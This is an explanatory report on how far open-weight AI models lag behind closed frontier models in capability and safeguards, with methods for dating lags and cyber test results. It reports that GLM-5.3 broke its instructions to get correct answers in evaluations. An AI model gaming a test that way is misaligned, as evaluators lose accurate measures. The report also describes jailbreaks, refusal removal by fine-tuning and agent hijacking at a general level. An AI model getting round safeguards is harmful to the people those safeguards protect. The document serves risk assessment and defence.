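# Measuring the lag between frontier AI capability and the safeguards of open-weight models

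## Open weights, closed models and the safeguards each can have

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that people can use only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat application. Closed models are currently at the frontier, meaning the highest capability of any publicly known model at a given date, and open-weight models tend to match them some months later. Developers of closed models guard against misuse by training the models to decline dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. Measuring how quickly comparable protections reach open-weight models is harder than measuring the lag in capability, because there is no agreed scale for how well protected a model is.

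### What a download contains

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training has set. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. Its MIT licence lets people use and change it almost without restriction. Copying a leading model's finished weights costs next to nothing, although training the model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

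The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 that summer, and its procedure shows the practical difference between open-weight and closed models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, so none of the test questions passed through Z.ai's systems. CAISI could not run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its own servers and had to send them its questions through an API, a connection by which one program makes requests of another.

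The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, training data and code are free for any use. Customers can fine-tune some closed models, that is, train them further on their own examples. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-5, but it keeps the altered weights and can monitor how customers use them. Open-weight and closed models therefore differ more in who holds the weights than in whether users can change the model. "Open-weight" is also a weaker term than "open source". Meta's Llama models have downloadable weights, but Meta attaches a restrictive licence and does not release the training code.

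### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard is any technical or access measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious misuse. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. The usual example is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the computers of whoever hosts it. For example, an output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those that would help with, say, making a weapon. Leading closed models generally have both kinds of safeguard.

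Safeguards on both open-weight and closed models can fail against a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their models harder to jailbreak but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. A closed model's operator, though, can notice the attempt, fix the weakness for every user at once and close the attacker's account.

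An output filter is not part of a model's weights, so downloading the weights does not include it. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a research body inside the British government), gives some reasons to do so. The filter can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and save work for companies that build products on the model. But anyone who runs the model can leave the filter off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

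A freshly downloaded copy of an open-weight model still refuses whatever its developer trained it to refuse, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with further training. UK AISI's researchers judged in 2025 that people could, within minutes, undo even the fine-tuning methods designed to resist such changes.

A more durable model-level safeguard is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. UK AISI, working with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, found this more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. The result may not carry over to every model or subject. Casper and colleagues cite one failed attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and regard it as an open question whether filtering can help in fields such as computer security, where attackers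 and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The same model can have different safeguards depending on where it runs. Z.ai can protect the version of GLM-5.2 that it hosts itself, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that this protection disappears when someone runs the weights on other hardware. Anyone comparing models therefore has to decide which version to test. For its safeguard tests, CAISI left the American closed models' system-level safeguards on, as they are for the public, and ran GLM-5.2 with none added, as someone who had downloaded it would. This is a fair comparison of what a would-be misuser faces but a poor one of refusal training alone, since the closed models also had filters. For its capability tests, CAISI turned the system-level safeguards off so that refusals would not lower the scores.

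CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with prompts, without altering the model's weights, so it calls the results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### Release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch or changed the copies already on other people's machines.

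Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Closed weights could in principle also circulate outside their developer's control if they were stolen, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

The features that make open weights hard to control are also much of what people value in them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the benefits. Organisations can host the models privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. They can adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for computing. They can also rely on the models because providers cannot change or withdraw them. But this means that developers cannot recall a model after releasing it, and the privacy that protects an organisation's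 confidential records also prevents developers from noticing misuse.

UK AISI also says that open weights support collaboration and innovation, let many more people probe models for faults, and make the market less concentrated. Some safety research, including some of the institute's own, needs direct access to weights. Bengio and colleagues add that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the extra risk of release, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

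### Why the timing matters

GLM-5.2 reached that point in at least one field. CAISI rated its ability in cyber operations as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI got a similar result with its own offensive-cyber tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Someone whom a closed model refuses can therefore turn to GLM-5.2, and will still be able to in the future because nobody can recall its weights.

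The delay before open-weight models catch up with the best closed models gives some protection. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without the same safeguards. The delay helps only as far as defenders use it. Developers can also lengthen it. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

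One argument for being less worried is that a release adds little risk if its capabilities are already easy to get elsewhere. Researchers call this added risk the marginal risk. Another is that open-weight models may lack the abilities that matter most. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their system-level safeguards off, averaged 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants.

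Both points have limits. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small marginal risks, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. In the same round of tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole corporate network in one run out of ten, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to well-protected companies, but it suggests a danger to small and poorly defended ones.

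### Three lags

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag depends on the skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months for cyber capability alone as of October 2026.

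The safeguard lag is the time between closed models meeting a stated safeguard standard and comparable open-weight models meeting it. Its length depends heavily on the standard. Open-weight models could plausibly one day meet a standard that requires a model to refuse nearly all of a fixed set of questions about biological weapons, even when the tester adds well-known jailbreaks. If the standard also requires the refusals to survive deliberate changes to the weights, the lag could be far longer. Self-hosted models can never meet a standard that requires the developer to be able to ban users.

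The evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the first public test of its dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, so the lag is seven days if counted from user access and minus four days if counted from the deadline for publishing the weights.

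All three lags are differences between dates, and the dates can be inconsistent. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's release date as June 16, but Sivesind gives June 13. CAISI's assessment of the model is dated July 8 but quotes a stock-market value from July 17, so it may have been published later than its stated date.

### Who produces the data

Most of this report's estimates of the general capability lag come from Epoch AI, which does not campaign for policies. It depends mainly on grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* also discloses paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with investments in AI and semiconductor stocks.

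UK AISI tests both capabilities and safeguards on a budget of £66 million a year. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It relies on AI companies' cooperation for access to closed models before release, but it can test open weights without anyone's permission.

CAISI does similar work within the US Department of Commerce and has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It is less neutral between countries. It now has a new name, and its mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international standards, so there is reason to look for a second source when it finds a Chinese model behind or poorly protected. UK AISI provides one for GLM-5.2's cyber capability, which it also placed level with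 that of Claude Opus 4.6 on its shorter tasks, though the two institutes work together.

CAISI may also not be able to keep publishing its findings. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the agency had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the order. CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

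Academic groups study the effects of altering weights. They also build benchmarks, such as the exploit-building test from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI used on both Chinese models. These groups overlap with the other producers. For example, Casper's co-authors include staff of UK AISI, Hugging Face and FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models. Non-profit testers like FAR.AI and SaferAI exist to reduce AI risks, which gives them a motive to look hard for failures and perhaps to publicise the worst ones.

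Developers know their models best, but they also have the most to gain from good results and choose which results to publish. Z.ai reported strong coding scores for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found no results from the company on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

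## How to define and calculate the two lags

A graph of capability over time can have one line for the best closed model released so far and a lower line for the best open-weight model. The horizontal gap is the number of months between the closed line reaching a given level and the open line reaching it. The vertical gap is the number of points between the lines on a given date.

Epoch AI draws both lines with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines multiple benchmarks. On May 28, 2026, the top closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.35 points, and the top open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.60. The vertical gap was 7.75 points. Closed models had first passed 151.60 on November 18, 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, so the horizontal gap was 191 days, or 6.3 months.

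One gap can change while the other stays the same. If the frontier rises by one point a month, a horizontal gap of six months equals a vertical gap of six points. If progress then doubles in speed and the horizontal gap stays at six months, the vertical gap grows to twelve points. Defenders need the horizontal gap to know how much time they have, while the vertical gap measures how much weaker the open-weight models are.

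A point on an index has no obvious meaning, but some index developers explain how to interpret it. CAISI builds its scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On this scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard techniques.

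### Four dates and an identity

To calculate the lags, one has to choose a capability level and a safeguard standard, then find four dates:

- A(closed): when a closed model at that level first became available
- A(open): when the weights of a model at that level first became available
- G(closed): when closed models at that level met the standard
- G(open): when open-weight models at that level met the standard

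The definitions follow from these:

- Capability lag = A(open) − A(closed)
- Safeguard lag = G(open) − G(closed)
- Exposure period = G(open) − A(open), or zero if this is negative

The exposure period is the time during which people can get the capability in open weights that do not meet the standard. It is zero if the developer finishes the safeguards before publishing the weights. Z.ai attempted this by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), it planned to spend the two weeks after the August 14 announcement testing and strengthening its controls. A(open) for GLM-5.3 is the day the weights came out, because until then Z.ai could still restrict or withdraw the model.

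It is tempting to calculate the exposure period by subtracting the capability lag from the safeguard lag. To see why this can go wrong, start from the definition of the exposure period, then add and subtract both closed-model dates:

G(open) − A(open) = [G(open) − G(closed)] − [A(open) − A(closed)] + [G(closed) − A(closed)]

The exposure period equals the safeguard lag minus the capability lag, plus the time closed models took to meet the standard after reaching the capability.

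Suppose a closed model reaches some capability in month 0 and closed models meet the standard in month 1. An open-weight model reaches the same capability in month 5, and open-weight models meet the standard in month 14. The capability lag is 5 months, the safeguard lag is 13 and the exposure period is 9. Subtracting the capability lag from the safeguard lag gives only 8, because it leaves out the month in which the closed model was also below the standard. If the closed developer had instead met the standard a month before release, the safeguard lag would be 15 months and subtraction would give 10, with the exposure period still 9. Subtraction gives the exposure period only when closed models meet the standard at the same time as they reach the capability.

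The closed-model dates cancel out, so the open-weight dates are enough to calculate an exposure period that has already ended. The closed-model dates are still useful for forecasting. When a closed model reaches a new capability, the open-weight dates are in the future, and one way to estimate them is to add typical lags to the closed-model dates. By the same identity, if the capability lag in the example shrinks from 5 months to 3 and the other dates stay the same, the exposure period grows from 9 months to 11.

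### Which closed model counts as a match

An open-weight model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier closed one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 when it was released on April 20, 2026, but the top closed score had jumped from 150.21 to 153.45 in November 2025. Its lag on release day therefore depends on whether one counts from the date a closed model reached 150.21 or the date one reached 153.45.

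| Matching rule | Closed model | Its release date | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First closed model to score at least as high | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | November 18, 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Last closed record-holder with a lower score | GPT-5 Pro (150.21) | October 7, 2025 | 6.4 months |
| The same, but ignoring records set by less than one point | GPT-5 (150.00) | August 7, 2025 | 8.4 months |

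The last two rows differ because GPT-5 Pro scored 0.21 points higher than GPT-5, a lead far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the GitHub user yaroslavvb, applies the top row's rule to a different index. That rule gives the shortest lag of the three because it dates the whole jump to the day the closed line rose above the open-weight model.

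Epoch AI's rule allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by bootstrapping. It refitted the index to many random samples of its benchmark results, drawn with repeats allowed, which gave each model a range of scores. Epoch AI counted the open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the samples.

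Epoch AI used a paired bootstrap, which compares the two models within the same sample. A new sample can raise or lower many scores together, but a shift that affects both models equally does not change which one is ahead. Comparing the models' separate uncertainty ranges would not account for these shared shifts. The ranges overlap, at 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the overlap does not show how often Kimi K2.6 would score higher.

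The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in favor of open-weight models. Gemini 3 Pro is 1.85 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, but if Kimi K2.6 scores higher in at least one sample out of twenty, the two count as level and the search for a match moves on to later closed models. A later match means a shorter lag. Epoch AI's average lag is four months under this rule, and it would be six if the open-weight model needed the higher best estimate. Requiring the open-weight model to be significantly better would make the lag longer still.

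Under this rule, noisier scores make it easier for a model to win 5% of the samples, so a new open-weight model with few benchmark results can look closer to the frontier than it is.

The lag also depends on which days are measured, because it grows by one day every day between releases. By the top rule in the table, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind when it came out and 6.3 months behind on May 28. Studies that measure the lag only on release days, as yaroslavvb does, record it at its shortest. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance across ECI scores instead of across days, so any change between its two estimates may come partly from the method.

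### Lucky winners and unfinished races

Researchers can also calculate the capability lag without an index. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, sets thresholds on 17 separate benchmarks, usually at every five percentage points. The lag for each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, crossed some of the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

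The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, which can exaggerate the lag when more closed models than open-weight models are tested. Suppose that ten closed models and two open-weight models all have a true score of 50%, and that chance moves each measured score by about two points either way. On average, the best of the ten closed models would score about 53% and the best of the two open-weight models about 51%. The closed models would appear two points ahead although there is no real difference. If the frontier rises by a point a month, this would add two months to the lag. The WeirdML team acknowledges this bias, known as the winner's curse, and notes that benchmarks usually include more closed models.

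Gaps in testing cause a related problem, since an untested model can't be recorded as crossing a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out on April 24, 2026, but Epoch AI's data from late May has no ECI score for it. The WeirdML team drops a threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the result. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made these judgments, and the team overruled some as too cautious. This is a reasonable way to handle patchy data, but it makes the results depend partly on guesses about untested models.

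Each completed lag also needs a date. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 could be assigned to September 2024, when the lag began, or January 2025, when it ended. Dating a lag to its start gives a forward-looking gap, the time open-weight models will take to match today's frontier. Dating it to its end gives a backward-looking gap, the age of the frontier that today's open-weight models have matched.

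Defenders mostly want to know the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until open-weight models have caught up. Using only the cases where they already have would make recent lags look too short, because it would leave out the slower cases still in progress. The WeirdML team therefore reports backward-looking gaps. UK AISI similarly warns that its own matches between open and closed models in cyber tasks do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

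A backward-looking gap leaves out anything that open-weight models have not yet matched. An earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that open-weight models still had not caught up with the o1 models on WeirdML's tasks 11 months after o1-preview's release. The lag behind the same OpenAI advance was therefore 4.3 months on some thresholds and more than 11 months on WeirdML.

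### Why safeguards are harder to date

A line showing the best score so far is a suitable measure of capability because people can keep using an old model if its successor is worse. DeepSeek-V3.1, from August 2025, scored 138.89 on the ECI, while the DeepSeek-R1 update from May scored 142.19. The line for open-weight models did not fall, because the R1 update was still available.

The same approach can mislead when applied to safeguards. Someone who wants help with an attack will look for the least protected model that is capable enough, so one well-protected open-weight model achieves little if the next release at the same capability level has weaker protection. G(open) could be the date when the first open-weight model meets the standard, or the date after which every new model at that capability level does. The later date is more relevant to risk but harder to establish, because any new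 release could overturn it.

Another problem is that there is no agreed scale of protection, so G(open) depends on the standard chosen. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build exploits. Publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in material such as emails to take control of an AI agent, never succeeded against the model, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A standard that covered only hijacking and openly malicious requests might put G(open) at GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, but GLM-5.2 would fail a standard that also covered exploit-building.

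Averaging such tests into one score could hide a complete failure in one area, and a misuser would choose that area. It is more informative to set a minimum score for each kind of misuse and require a model to meet them all, or to calculate a separate safeguard lag for each.

Safeguard tests also get harder over time as testers add newly discovered jailbreaks, so refusing 95% of harmful requests under all known jailbreaks is harder in 2026 than it was in 2025. If a closed model passed the 2025 test and an open-weight model has to pass the 2026 test, part of the measured lag comes from the harder test. A fair comparison uses the same questions and attacks for both models.

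Finally, a safeguard can't be dated until someone tests it. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2 at least three weeks after the weights came out. This delay is a minor problem for open weights, because a downloaded model does not change. If its refusals pass a given test in July, they would have passed the same test in June. The operator of a closed model may have changed its filters since release, so a test is good evidence only for the day it was run.

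### Standards that no open-weight model has met

If no open-weight model has met the standard, G(open) has no date and the safeguard lag is right-censored, meaning that only its minimum is known. For example, if closed models met a standard in January and no open-weight model had met it by December, the lag is at least 11 months. Leaving such cases out of an average would bias it towards standards that were easy to meet. Counting them at their minimum would also make the average too low.

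Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they deal with it through survival analysis. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works out the share of cases still waiting after each length of time:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every waiting time up to t at which a wait ended

Here d is the number of waits that ended at that point and n is the number still under observation just before it.

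In a hypothetical example with six standards, open-weight models met three after 4, 9 and 13 months. The other three are still unmet after 6, 10 and 18 months.

| Months waited | Standards still under observation | Standards met | Estimated share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

At nine months, only four standards remain in the calculation, because open-weight models have already met one and the record for another stops at six months. The estimated share still unmet falls below half at 13 months, which is therefore the median safeguard lag. The three completed waits average only 8.7 months. The estimate also gives a 63% chance that a standard will go unmet for a full year.

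Real estimates from six cases would be very uncertain. The method also assumes that the unfinished cases are otherwise like the rest. This could easily be wrong if closed developers have adopted stricter standards over time, because the newest cases, which have the shortest records, would then also have the standards that are hardest to meet.

If open-weight models have not met any of the standards, the estimated share stays at 100% and there is no median. Researchers can still put a limit on how fast the models are likely to catch up. Suppose five standards have been followed for a year each, or 60 months in total, without a success. If the monthly rate of success were constant at 5%, the chance of no successes would be e^(−0.05 × 60), which is about 5%. An average wait of less than 20 months would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data.

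None of this applies to standards that open-weight models can never meet, such as user bans, where the lag is infinite. Counting these as unfinished cases would lengthen the estimated lag for standards that open-weight models could one day meet.

### The newest model and all the earlier ones

The exposure period ends when new open-weight models meet the standard, but people can still run the unprotected models released before then. In the example with four dates, the weights published in month 5 remain usable after better-protected models arrive in month 14. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are measuring only new open-weight models or all weights ever released.

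In the example, the exposure period for the flow is 9 months. Exposure for the stock also begins in month 5, but it lasts until the capability is no longer dangerous, for instance because defenders have repaired the software flaws that the model can exploit. If they finish in month 30, the exposure period for the stock is 25 months. This calculation doesn't use G(open), so safeguards on later models cannot shorten the stock's exposure period.

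Those safeguards can still limit how dangerous the stock becomes. If the model from month 14 is more capable than the one from month 5, a misuser can go back to the older model but will not get the extra ability from it. Each capability level therefore needs its own calculation. A single exposure period for all open-weight models would mix old capabilities, which nobody can take back, with new ones that developers still have time to protect.

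## How quickly open-weight models match frontier capability

Published estimates of the capability lag range from about two to ten months. The shorter estimates mostly come from public tests of general ability, while private tests and multi-step cyber tasks tend to give longer ones.

### General capability

Using its general index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a gap of about seven points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months and the gap was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

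Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a matching rule that is generous to open-weight models. Converting the eight-point gap into time gives an estimate that doesn't depend on that rule. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, eight points take about seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6 to 9 months. Epoch AI's data are therefore closer to other testers' longer estimates than its four-month headline figure suggests.

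By September 1, 2026, the gap on the same index was five points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That is a little over four months at the same speed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source software, also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from tests by METR, a non-profit. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can.

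The newest figures are from December 3, 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on December 1. People who can use only American open weights, perhaps because of an employer's rules, are therefore about three months further behind.

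CAISI reports longer lags. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and rated its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI based this rating on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

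These averages cover very different results on individual tests. The table gives some of the success rates from CAISI's July assessment.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | not tested | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 78% | 80% |
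| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

Every model scored at least 95% on the three mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer show a gap. The best closed models solved nearly twice as much as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

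Epoch AI has also measured two narrower lags. On questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which test visual and spatial reasoning, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind. It also found that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. The second lag matters more to someone without access to a server, since GLM-5.2 and other leading open-weight models are far too large for a home computer.

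### Cyber capability

UK AISI compared open and closed models on two kinds of cyber test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest normally require more than ten years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

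The lag is larger on the institute's simulated networks, which test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

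UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, taking both kinds of test together. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months.

Kimi K3, released soon afterwards, was stronger than GLM-5.2. In UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 of the corporate network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes did not convert these scores into a lag in months. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is very uncertain because they based it only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

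Raschka's figures show Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier in general capability. Counting back from July 27, the deadline for publishing its weights, gives April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3 therefore seems to have caught up with GPT-5.5 in general capability while remaining behind it at building exploits. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differs by three points between CAISI's own assessment and the joint one.

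GLM-5.3 was a larger step. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, which put the model slightly ahead of the best American models at finding flaws. It scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was much weaker at exploiting flaws, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on the ExploitGym benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

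Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

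Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

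Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capability comes from a separate index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases the estimate on GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that index. Which frontier model GLM-5.3 is matched with depends on the starting date. Counting back from October 16, when Epoch AI published the result, gives roughly the release of Mythos Preview. Counting back from the end of August, when Z.ai planned to release the weights, gives February and Claude Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 had already matched in CAISI's tests. The October date fits the other evidence better. If it is right, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind when its weights came out.

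Some of GLM-5.3's scores may overstate its capability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions to get correct answers. Testers who count such answers as successes will overestimate what a model can do, whether it is open-weight or closed.

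### Biology

There is much less evidence about a lag in biology. CAISI's science tests mix biology with physics and chemistry and do not score biology separately. All the leading models now do well on the multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, so similar scores on it are little evidence that the lag is small. GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview scored 93%, a difference within the margin of error. A high score is also weak evidence that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

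CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions in its safeguard tests. It graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results do not measure capability. UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The cyber lag of 4 to 7 months therefore cannot be used to predict when an open-weight model could help as much with a biological weapon as today's best closed models.

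### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how far apart the estimates for a single model can be.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated corporate network | None as weak (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
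| CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

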